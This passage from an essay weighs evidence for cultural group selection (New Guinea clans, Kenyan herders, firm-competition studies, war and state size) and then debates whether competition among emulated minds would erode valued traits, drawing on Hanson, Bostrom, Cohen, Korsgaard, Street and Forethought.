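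The result depends on how different the groups are. If 60 people share in one group and 40 in the other, selection between groups adds only 0.3 points, selection within them takes away 2.0, and sharing declines. In this model the norm spreads in a given round if

F × b > c

Here b is the benefit a sharer gives the group, c is the cost to the sharer, and F is the proportion of variation in the norm that lies between groups. With these costs and benefits, F has to exceed 0.2 for sharing to spread. It is 0.36 in the 80–20 case and 0.04 in the 60–40 case. Muir's group-selected hens improved for a similar reason, since he housed each family together, which put much of the variation between cages.

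### What keeps groups different

One good round is not enough to preserve sharing, because sharers in the example leave fewer successors than their neighbours every time and, if nothing else happened, would eventually vanish from both groups. Migration would also make the groups more alike, which is why most biologists doubt that group selection on genes explains much human cooperation. Among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, geneticists found no F above 0.002. By the rule above, a sacrifice could spread there only if its benefit were at least 500 times the giver's loss.

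Learned norms can stay different between groups because newcomers often adopt local customs and groups punish people who don't. If punishment in the generous group reduced each non-sharer's successors by 0.15, non-sharers would leave 1.25 successors and sharers 1.3, so sharing would have the advantage. The stingy group could continue without such punishment. Each norm would be stable where it was common, and competition between groups would then decide which spread. This process can work in large groups with a good deal of migration, provided that newcomers conform faster than they arrive. It fails in models that assume complete mixing in every generation or slow conformity.

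Some groups must also replace others, and *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes three ways this can happen: a group grows faster, its neighbours copy its customs, or it wins direct fights over resources.

Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, useful or not. A city of emulated minds could require a weekly day of music and keep the custom as long as the fine for skipping it exceeded what a worker gained by doing so. Competition between cities would then erode the custom only as fast as cities grew, failed or copied each other.

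### Clans in New Guinea

The speed of that process is easiest to judge from New Guinea, where anthropologists recorded many wars between small clans. *The New Guinea Puzzle* (Turchin) reports extinction rates that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) calculated from these records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* The share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% among the peoples studied, with a median of 16.7%. Clans usually died out when they lost a war and their members scattered to relatives in other clans. Most members survived, but their clan's customs could disappear once they had to live by another clan's.

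Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single helpful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If clans without the custom fail at the median rate, clans with it never fail, and surviving clans of each kind replace the failed ones in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a fifth each generation. The custom then spreads from 10% to 90% of clans in about 24 generations, or 600 years. If it only halves the risk of failing, this takes about 1,150 years.

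The New Guinea rates measure how often groups failed. They don't show that any particular custom made clans fail less often, so they establish only that the process had time to work.

Turchin, who studies the rise of states, adds that the frequent failure of small groups may not increase cooperation on a larger scale. The clans mostly fought other clans that spoke the same language. Mountains and forest protected the language groups from one another, and more than a thousand languages survive on the island. Turchin infers that competition between language groups was very weak, which would explain why so much war produced no states.

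### Herders in northern Kenya

If competition between groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should be most willing to help those who share their culture. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples who compete for pasture and water and raid each other's cattle. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper conduct. F was between 0.002 and 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within a people, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of peoples. By the simple rule, a sacrifice for one's people would spread if its benefit were roughly 5 to 11 times the loss to the person making it, whereas a sacrifice for one's clan would need a benefit at least 17 times the loss.

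Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another people. The more the two groups differed in their norms, the fewer participants said the character ought to cooperate. Raising F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would say so. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as one would expect if much of the selection happened through war.

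The main difficulty is that peoples who live farther apart also differ more. The correlation between distance and difference was 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that distance had no significant effect of its own, and that raiding norms, the best predictor, were less closely correlated with distance (0.63). The study also compared only four peoples, which form six pairs, and this limits what it can show however many people answered.

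In the one exception to this pattern, the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, even though their norms are closer to those of the other clans. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on Samburu goodwill. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have settled on this norm through deliberation. If so, people can sometimes choose a useful norm without waiting for groups with worse norms to fail.

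### Fairness between strangers

In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from three experimental games in 15 populations. In the first, a player divided a sum of money with an anonymous stranger. In the second, the stranger could refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the third, a bystander could pay to punish an unfair division. People gave more in populations that bought a larger share of their food, and people in larger communities punished more. Followers of world religions such as Islam and Christianity were fairer on some measures but not all.

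Henrich's team argued that fairness to strangers developed alongside markets, religions and large settlements, and is not simply human nature. That fits cultural group selection, since societies that could trade and live in large numbers would have outgrown others. It fits equally well with people learning, through trade with strangers, that fair dealing benefits them. The team's games show that norms differ from place to place, but not why the fairer ones spread.

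Gu, Mao and Johnson (2022), in *Evidence supporting a cultural evolutionary theory of prosocial religions*, found fewer workplace injuries in American communities where more people belonged to a religion. Avoiding accidents takes cooperation, so religious norms may help a community. But as in the earlier work, the researchers did not observe careful communities replacing careless ones.

### Competition between firms

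Firms fail far more often than peoples do, so they offer a quicker test. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) examines whether workers whose employers face more competition are more likely to say, in answer to a standard survey question, that most people can be trusted.

Francois and colleagues found that among 614 American workers, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms made a smaller share of sales. The difference between the two extremes would be about 19 percentage points. Because workers in competitive industries may differ in other ways, the researchers also studied banking reforms. American states began letting in outside banks at different times, and these reforms made credit easier to get and led to many new firms. Trust did not change for about three years after a state's reform, then rose by an estimated 1.6 points for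 every year since the reform. That would come to 16 points over a decade, which is a large effect to attribute to banking law. The researchers also followed 6,447 German workers between 2003 and 2013. Those who moved to a more competitive industry tended to become more trusting, and those who moved to a less competitive one tended to become less trusting.

They then ran an experiment in Paris. Two strangers each received €10 and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each euro contributed returned only 75 cents to the player who gave it, so players earned the most by keeping everything. Players changed partners after every round. The median contribution began at about €2 and fell below €1 by the nineteenth round. Other players competed against a rival pair and received their share of the pot only if they had contributed at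 least as much as the rivals. Their contributions began at just under €5 and stayed above €6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67% of the players who had faced rivals said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% of those who had not.

Competition between groups in the laboratory changed which choice earned each player the most money. If everyone else puts in €10, a player who faces no rivals gets €15 by doing the same and €17.50 by keeping the money. With rivals, a player who holds back even €1 keeps that €1 and gets nothing from the pot. No group failed and nobody copied a winner, so the experiment shows that people respond to competition between groups by cooperating, not that such competition selects cooperative norms. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* makes the related point that only direct conflict should make people behave differently when a rival is present,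 because groups that win by growing faster or attracting imitators need their members to cooperate all the time.

Competition between firms doesn't always build trust either. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews experiments in which competition rewarded reliable sellers, especially when buyers could see their record, but also research suggesting that market incentives crowd out moral motives. The outcome seems to depend on the rules of the competition.

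### War and the size of states

The test covering the longest period is *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013), which uses a computer model of societies fighting over territory in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, costly institutions that hold a large society together, such as a bureaucracy or a shared religion, tended to disappear unless war was intense. War grew more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe, and was less intense in rugged country. The paper compares the places where the model produced large states with the historical record.

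The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. Currie, Turchin and colleagues then tested the idea statistically against rival explanations in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (2020). Large societies were more common nearer the steppe and where people had farmed for longer, but not where the land was naturally more productive.

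Both results support the view that war enlarged the scale on which people cooperated, but they provide less evidence about how. Conquerors may have forced the losers into bigger states, and rulers under threat may have chosen to copy a neighbour's tax system. The model treats institutions as something a society has or lacks, so it doesn't distinguish willing cooperation from obedience.

### The objections

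The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known criticism in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He argued that people design institutions deliberately, much as Yudkowsky argues about firms. He added that a state counts as successful when it becomes large, rich or influential, not when it leaves many copies of itself, so calling this selection adds little to ordinary history. He also doubted that winning groups depend on willing sacrifice. Men in tribal wars prefer ambushes to open battle and hang back unless others shame or punish them, and empires have fought with conscripts, slaves and mercenaries.

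Handley and Mathew's account already includes punishment. Turkana warriors who show cowardice on a raid get a beating and a fine from men of their own age, so joining in is usually the prudent choice. The theory is meant to explain which behaviour a group enforces and whom that behaviour benefits. This answers Pinker's objection about norms but partly concedes his point about motives, because if competition between groups spreads enforcement, the resulting cooperation can rest on fear as easily as on affection.

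Other critics attribute the same cooperation to individual advantage. People may help strangers because their instincts evolved in small bands where nearly everyone would meet again. They may favour those who share their customs because it is easier to coordinate with them. Or influential people may promote norms that suit themselves. Handley and Mathew reply that if familiarity explained cooperation, cooperation should depend on distance, and that easier coordination doesn't explain why someone gives up a chance to steal.

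Their answer about influential people relies on the cost of raiding. In one Turkana area, raids account for a fifth of all male deaths. Herders would gain from peace, and elders sometimes try to negotiate it, yet the norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. But Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, herders who live near the Turkana, men who had raided most in their youth had more wives and children later in life. Norms that favour raiding could therefore survive without selection between groups, because they reward successful raiders.

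Groups also seldom copy a rival completely, and selection between groups doesn't explain which customs they take. Carlos Santana and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that losing groups adopt some of the winners' customs and leave others, as when a people takes up a conqueror's religion but keeps its own gods. Studies of other animals suggest that cultural difference need not lead to hostility. According to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, neighbouring groups of bonobos prefer different prey but tolerate each other.

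The evidence fits cultural group selection on several points where it could have contradicted the theory, but it is indirect. No study has tracked a norm as it spread from group to group and shown that groups without it failed because they lacked it. In most of the cases, selection among groups probably worked together with individual advantage and deliberate choice, in proportions that are not yet known.

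### Groups that can be copied whole

Clans of copied minds would meet the conditions for group selection far better than human groups do. Members of a clan start out identical, so at first all the variation in inherited norms lies between clans, F is 1, and the rule reduces to b > c. A sacrifice would spread if its benefit to the rest of the clan exceeded its cost at all, whereas among Kenyan peoples the benefit would have to be at least five times the cost.

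The same holds for the mixed teams that Hanson expects firms to copy as units, because the giver loses nothing by being generous when every member gets the same number of copies.

Cities would gain much less from this, because their populations would hardly differ if the same thousand clans supplied the workers everywhere. If 52% of the minds in one city and 48% in another would help a stranger, F is 0.0016, and helping would have to benefit others 625 times as much as it harms the helper in order to spread. Selection between cities could still act on laws and customs that the residents enforced, as it may have done among human societies.

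Copying would also help customs spread faster. The 24 generations that a custom needed to spread in the New Guinea calculation would take two years if a sixth of the firms without it failed every month. Hanson expects the early em era to last about that long. A failing firm could also imitate a rival completely by licensing copies of its whole team, with their friendships and habits, instead of guessing which habits mattered.

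Whether a clan would act as one body is less certain. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists five properties of groups that behave like a single organism: communication that integrates the members, ways to act as one, little inherited variation, a common fate, and ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour. Copying guarantees only little inherited variation. A common fate depends on who owns the hardware. If each copy must pay its own rent, two copies of one person can compete for the same job.

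Shulman thinks competition would favor clans of copies whose members accept deletion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he guesses that such a clan could do short tasks several times as productively by starting each task with its most alert saved copy. It could also try out training methods on thousands of its members and keep only the best result. And it could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies of its most skilled member, without relying on patents or courts. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would be enough to price out minds that care about their own survival.

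Hanson was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that species and organisations achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones, and that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. He thinks property rights and contracts would deliver most of the gains, since a copy could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay its way. He does expect all the workers in a given line of work to be copies of one highly trained em, which would help them coordinate a bit better. He expects loyal groups to be somewhat larger than today's teams and firms, but far smaller than a civilisation.

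### Loyalty inside, hostility outside

The groups that competition favours need not be kind to outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of their own members in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would never accept such losses. A superorganism could, because it would rebuild its numbers on captured hardware, and to its members the loss would be like the routine deletions of their working day. Its members' willingness to be deleted for the group would make them cooperate with each other, but would also make the group more dangerous to its neighbours.

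Peaceful competition might have a different effect. In the Paris experiment, a generous contribution from a rival raised a player's trust in people as much as one from a partner, even though it cost the player money. Francois and colleagues infer that players were learning what people in general are like. Nobody in that game could rob or injure a rival, whereas the Kenyan herders can do both, and their norms are harshest towards the peoples they exchange raids with. Whether emulated clans came to trust outsiders might therefore depend on whether the law limited them to competing on price and quality.

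Even among loyal minds, group selection would protect a valued trait only if the trait helped the group more than it hurt it. Trust and honesty among colleagues would often meet that condition, and singing together might if it bound a team. Solitary reading probably wouldn't, and neither would kindness to a clan that had nothing to offer in return. A trait that lowered the output of everyone who had it would fare worse than under competition between individuals alone, because selection between groups would also work against it.

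Hanson argues in a post on Overcoming Bias that the harshest contests have done the most to shape culture, so religions came to support wars and early industrial norms came to support trade. In his view, something unusual, such as open inquiry, can be preserved for long only as part of a package of customs that wins. Copying whole teams would keep a package together, because a buyer who wanted a team's discipline would also get its songs, at least until firms could edit the songs out.

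## Loss or legitimate change

If a firm edited a team of uploads so that they no longer sang, the members might not miss singing, though someone who had heard them might think they had lost something. Knowing which traits competition rewards doesn't settle who is right. That depends largely on whether to judge by the values people hold now, the values their successors will hold, or a standard independent of anyone's opinion.

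### Winning and worth

Bostrom imagines someone who would let competition continue because they think fitter minds deserve the world's resources more. He thinks few people would say this openly, but some may half-believe it out of respect for the natural order. He answers that if a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter than their victims, but that would not make the outcome good.

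Fitness also depends partly on laws and social attitudes, which help determine which types multiply. Under different rules, playful minds would be the fit ones, so Bostrom denies that protecting them would mean "helping the weak and unfit".

The plague example shows that winning a competition isn't enough to make an outcome good, but it doesn't show that a world of emulated workers would be bad. Germs have no lives that could go well, while the workers might have such lives. The comparison fits Bostrom's unconscious modules better than it fits tireless workers who love their jobs. A critic who calls the workers' world a loss has to explain what is missing from it and why that matters.

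### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to regret such a change even if the replacements are good. In his 2011 essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, he argued that people have reason to keep the valuable things that already exist, not just to create as much value as possible. Someone who would scrap every good thing as soon as a slightly better one came along doesn't properly value any of them. Cohen, a socialist, defended only things worth keeping, so his argument did not protect unjust institutions. He also accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement.

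Suppose each redesign of an emulated worker makes its life 1% better by some agreed measure but removes one trait, such as a taste for jokes. Someone who cares only about total value would approve every redesign. Cohen's view gives a reason to refuse many of them, and to notice that together they replace one kind of life with another.

Cohen's argument is a clearer case for protecting particular things than for protecting kinds of things. Two people's friendship can end while friendship continues, and an archived copy could preserve a person who loved jokes in a world where no one told them anymore. Everyone who has something valuable also has this reason to conserve it. Foragers had reason to keep their way of life, and emulated workers would have reason to keep theirs. Cohen's view therefore gives people reason to resist a change before it happens, but it gives their successors little reason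 to reverse it.

### Loss for whom

Bostrom counts the outcome as a disaster even if minds that love play survive and only their share of resources shrinks. This need not make anyone worse off, and the loss consists of good lives that never begin. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, rejects the idea behind this judgement. She holds that whatever is good must be good for someone, and concludes that there are no impersonal goods and that adding up goods across individuals makes no sense.

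If she is right, failing to create a galaxy of joyful minds is no loss to those minds. People alive now who want such minds to exist could still be disappointed, but the size of the loss would depend on how much they care, not on how many stars the fast growers took.

Many people will find it hard to accept that lives that never begin don't matter. If a plague made every mammal painlessly infertile, the existing animals could live out their lives, yet a world without mammals seems worse than one with them. Anyone who agrees gives some weight to lives that never begin, and has to decide how much, compared with the lives of the uploaded workers who exist instead.

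### What our ancestors would have thought of us

Hanson's remark that emulated minds would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors suggests a different reply to the charge of loss. 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* describes how much values have already changed. A thousand years ago, most farming societies thought slavery natural and expected commoners to obey their monarchs. Ten thousand years ago, most hunter-gatherer groups thought that overbearing men should be put in their place. Both would have disapproved of much that people value now. If their disapproval doesn't show that our values are worse, our disapproval of emulated workers' values doesn't show that those values are worse either.

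Hanson made a similar point in his Overcoming Bias reply to Alexander. He attributed Alexander's dislike of a working society to a forager's preference for leisure, and wrote that Alexander gave too little weight to the gains in population, comfort and lifespan since foraging times. He also argued that people today mostly admire workaholics, so they should be able to find value in emulated ones.

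This is a good argument against treating one's own distaste as proof, but it applies equally to every change, good or bad. People now would reject a return to slavery as firmly as foragers would have rejected kings, and the foragers' objection looks sound. Only some past objections were mistaken, so anyone judging a new change still has to examine the objections to it.

In a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also questions whether present values are worth defending. He argues that foragers developed norms to suppress dangerous competition within small bands, and he thinks people repeat this habit when they call for strong governance to protect shared human values from capitalism, genetic engineering or AI. He treats "good" and "evil" as social labels that may not guide his own choices. He argues that present values are drifting quickly into forms that can't sustain themselves, and concludes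 that they are "not so precious" and that a world government acting in their name would be bad.

In another post on Overcoming Bias that year, he advised readers to make peace with Darwinian evolution. He suggested that it reflected factors they didn't appreciate, though he granted that it was blind in many ways and unusually broken at present. One commenter warned against mistaking whatever wins for what is good. Another objected that a blind process has no aim, so it can't judge a way of life better than a person can. A third pointed out that some traits survive by luck, or because nothing has eliminated them yet.

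The drift argument is more convincing about whether values can stay the same than about what they are worth. If values will change whatever anyone does, the practical choice is between different ways of changing. But someone who learns that their love of open inquiry arose by accident has no reason to value it less. Hanson hopes that some of what people now find precious will survive as part of a package that wins, so he too judges the outcome by present values.

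### Values that suit their time

The historian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that values differ so much between eras because the way a society gets its energy determines which values help it succeed. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) summarises the steps in his argument. Foragers move around and own little, and a mistreated member can leave, so hierarchy seldom takes hold. Farmers have to stay put and divide their labour, so farming societies that accepted hierarchy did better. Fossil fuels then favoured societies that rewarded individual initiative.

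According to Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Morris thinks a new era, perhaps based on emulations of everyone's brain, may begin by 2082, and its values would again be very different. He resists saying that any era has the correct values. On this view, a preference for constant work would suit emulated minds just as respect for lords suited farmers.

In his review, Hanson accepts this explanation for foragers and farmers, who lived under strong selection for hundreds or thousands of generations, but doubts it for the industrial era. According to surveys, recent shifts towards democracy and equality came mostly from the same people changing their minds as they grew richer, and hardly at all from successful nations replacing others. Low birth rates are also hard to explain as an adaptation. Morris suggested that the rich might yet win by becoming widely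 copied emulations, but Hanson replied that low fertility hardly looks designed for that purpose.

Ranalli's main objection is that Morris confuses which society will win with which society a person would want to belong to. A society like ancient Rome may last for centuries, but that is little comfort to its slaves. Ranalli also rejects Morris's claim that farming required slavery, arguing that low returns on extra farm labour would be a reason to use fewer workers. If he is right, a successful economy could have done without some of the values that accompanied it, and the same could be true of an economy of emulated minds.

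Korsgaard replied to Morris in a chapter of his book, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*. She separated the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold, and argued that nobody can see their own values as merely the ones they happen to hold. A peasant who obeys his lord believes that lords deserve obedience. If he came to think that the belief existed only to keep the harvest coming in, he would no longer feel bound by it. In her view, Morris's theory can describe other people's values from outside, but nobody can use it to decide what to value. Morris did not accept that there was a separate set of real values to discover.

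In her earlier Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Korsgaard discussed the suspicion that politicians invented virtue to control people, and answered that an invention can still be real. Values that arose to serve farming or industry might also be worth holding, if they still seem right to people who know their origins. Friendship probably meets that standard, but respect for lords does not. A taste for constant work might meet it too, if the workers could learn how firms had selected them and still endorse that taste.

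Another contributor, the classicist Richard Seaford, complained that Morris had assumed without argument that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. According to Pitetti's *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2017), Seaford thought this made the ideology of late capitalism look like a law of nature, a charge that Morris dismissed. Whether or not the charge is fair to Morris, it applies to anyone who excuses the values of emulated workers on the ground that the market selected them, because people would make that market's rules.

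### What selection implies about our own standards

The philosopher Sharon Street posed a more basic problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She was attacking moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who thought their children's survival mattered left more descendants than parents who didn't. Street argued that a realist can explain how this influence relates to moral truth in only two ways, and that both fail:

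- If there is no relation, selection shaped people's judgements without regard to the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had turned out correct.
- If selection favoured people who could perceive moral truths, the realist is making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Some judgements led people to behave in ways that left more children, whether or not the judgements were true.

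Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks Street overstates how well evolution explains particular beliefs. A standard example of such an explanation traces the taboo on sex between siblings to an instinct. But the proposed instinct is an aversion to sex with people one grew up with, while the taboo concerns siblings and applies to everyone else's behaviour as well as one's own. Nobody has shown how the instinct could turn into the taboo. Cofnas still rejects moral realism, because even a speculative explanation of a belief means we don't need moral facts to account for it.

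If Street is right, the claim that a world without friendship would be worse, whatever anyone thought of it, loses much of its support. Her argument doesn't affect someone who says only that they care about friendship, have thought it over and will work to preserve it, because they never claimed to be detecting an independent fact. Street similarly gave up realism but kept the idea that people have reasons, which depend on what they already value. Her dilemma therefore leaves the standard in place for those who hold it and weakens only the claim that it binds everyone.

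Competition among emulated minds would shape their values at least as strongly as evolution shaped ours, so any doubt that selection casts on our values also applies to theirs and is no reason to prefer them.

Universal benevolence, the principle that everyone has reason to promote the welfare of all sentient beings impartially, may be an exception. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection can't explain belief in it. If only that principle survived evolutionary debunking, people should judge an economy of emulated minds by how well its members felt, and a trillion cheerful workers without art might count as a great success. Cofnas replies that he can construct an evolutionary explanation for this belief too, so it is no safer than the others.

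### Whether reflection would produce agreement

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends moral realism by pointing to the worldwide spread of liberal values, which he thinks people came to recognise as correct. If moral change tends towards the truth, the changes among emulated minds might be improvements. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character in a dialogue replies that the West had spent centuries acquiring colonies, so the same reasoning in 1750 would have favoured colonialism. Cofnas explains the spread without appealing to moral truth, arguing that many people gain personally from liberal values and that safer, richer societies make empathy easier.

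Forethought, a research organisation, reaches a similar view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, partly because these help with almost any goal. The agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, a life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become undifferentiated bliss, and someone who cared about fulfilling preferences would see little point in it. The further people pursue different goals, the further apart they may end up. Uploaded minds could diverge most, because they could modify themselves into a million different forms.

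Some past agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of federal pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so pressure can eventually produce sincere belief.

The essay argues that neither main theory of morality makes broad agreement likely. If there are independent moral truths, they may be so strange that people would refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who begin with different feelings and ideas of good reasoning have no reason to come to agree. Even two people who wanted only to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences were happiest and what kind of mind could have them.

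It presents trade as more promising than agreement. One group could turn the Milky Way into a paradise by ordinary standards while another filled the remaining galaxies with as much happiness as possible, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. But the groups can make this trade only while both exist and have something to offer, so competition that eliminated either one would rule it out.

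### Judging the process

People who can't agree on which values are best may still agree on which ways of changing them are acceptable. A common idea is that a change is legitimate if people come to it through reasoning or free choice, and illegitimate if it happens because the dissenters disappeared.

The two parts of the Price equation help to separate these routes. Suppose half of 1,000 minds care about rest. If 300 of those 500 change their minds, the proportion falls to 20%. It also falls to 20% if nobody changes their mind and the other 500 multiply to 2,000. The first fall comes entirely from changes within minds, and the second entirely from selection. But minds can change without reasons, for example because an employer edited them, so a change that doesn't come from selection still needs examining.

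One way to judge whether a change in values is a loss is to ask whether the original mind would have approved of it beforehand. Bostrom's proposed overseer would reverse any modification that failed this test. This protects a mind from becoming something it would have hated, but it would also have stopped a slaveholder from becoming an opponent of slavery. Asking for approval afterwards is too permissive, because an employer could edit a worker to approve of the edit.

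A third way to judge a change in values is to ask what people would approve after long and careful thought. Forethought doubts that this would settle much, partly because people disagree about how to think carefully and many would ignore the result. It compares the exercise to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

A workable rule has to require that people know what the change involves, can refuse it without ruin, and can go on living and arguing if they refuse. It also has to preserve their ability to reconsider. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, connects morality with "normative self-government", the ability to judge one's own motives and act on that judgement. A mind that lost this ability could no longer accept or reject anything for a reason.

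### Four cases

The abolition of slavery counts as legitimate change, although it did not come about through persuasion alone. Forethought notes that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, and in the United States it took a war. But enslaved people had never accepted slavery and could not refuse it, so a fair process had to count their objections. Abolition ended slaveholders' power over other people, but most slaveholders survived and could still argue their case. Cofnas's point that self-interest spreads liberal values doesn't undermine this conclusion, since a person's interest in not being a slave is a good reason to oppose slavery.

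The spread of farming fails the test, because farmers mostly outnumbered or displaced the foragers who might have objected. Yet almost everyone alive descends from farmers, and few would wish that farming had never spread. An illegitimate process can lead to a world that people are glad to live in, so the test can't replace a judgement about the outcome.

**A worker's choice to edit out boredom** is harder to judge. If the worker can safely refuse, understands the edit and keeps an unedited copy with the power to undo the edit, the choice resembles taking medicine. If it will lose its hardware unless it agrees, the choice is barely free. Boredom also helps people notice that their work isn't worth doing, so removing it makes later objections less likely. Forethought raises a similar worry about designing digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain, because much past moral progress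 came from groups that spoke up for themselves. Even free choices can produce a result nobody wants, since each clan may edit its workers only because it expects its rivals to do so.

The spread of a clan that firms copy because it never rests fails the test of reasons most clearly. Nobody persuades anyone that rest is worthless. Firms choose cheap work, and the change in values is a side effect. Members of the clan may have good lives, and they wrong nobody by existing. The strength of the complaint depends on what happens to the clans that rest. If they keep their hardware, they can object and perhaps bargain. If they lose it, the habit of resting disappears along with the last minds able to object.

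### How bad an unchosen future would be

Whether a future is evolutionary or chosen, in Assadi's sense, does not determine whether it is good. His definition counts only the wishes of the dominant actors, so slaveholders who made slavery permanent would count as having chosen their future, whatever their slaves wanted.

His case for worry depends on scale. The best possible future might contain far more lives, and far better ones, than a merely good future. If fitness and goodness are only loosely related, competition could lead to a good future and still miss most of the possible value. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 units, an evolutionary one 50, and the present world 1. The evolutionary future would be worth fifty times as much as the present but would miss 95% of the potential value. Someone like Korsgaard, who rejects adding up goods across individuals, would not accept this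 calculation.

People who do accept it differ about the numbers. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, once thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, largely because some people might aim at the good and trade with others. A future shaped by evolutionary forces is one of the things that could prevent this, according to Forethought. Evolution can reach a narrow target, as it did when flight evolved more than once, but only when reaching it gives a competitive advantage.

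Assadi is cautious about trying to prevent such a future. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to prevent that future may not succeed. A world government might be able to prevent it, but he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global dictatorship could stagnate for a very long time because it would have no outside rival to learn from or fall behind. It would also lock in its founders' mistakes. Rulers who had stopped moral change a thousand years ago to protect their values would have protected slavery.
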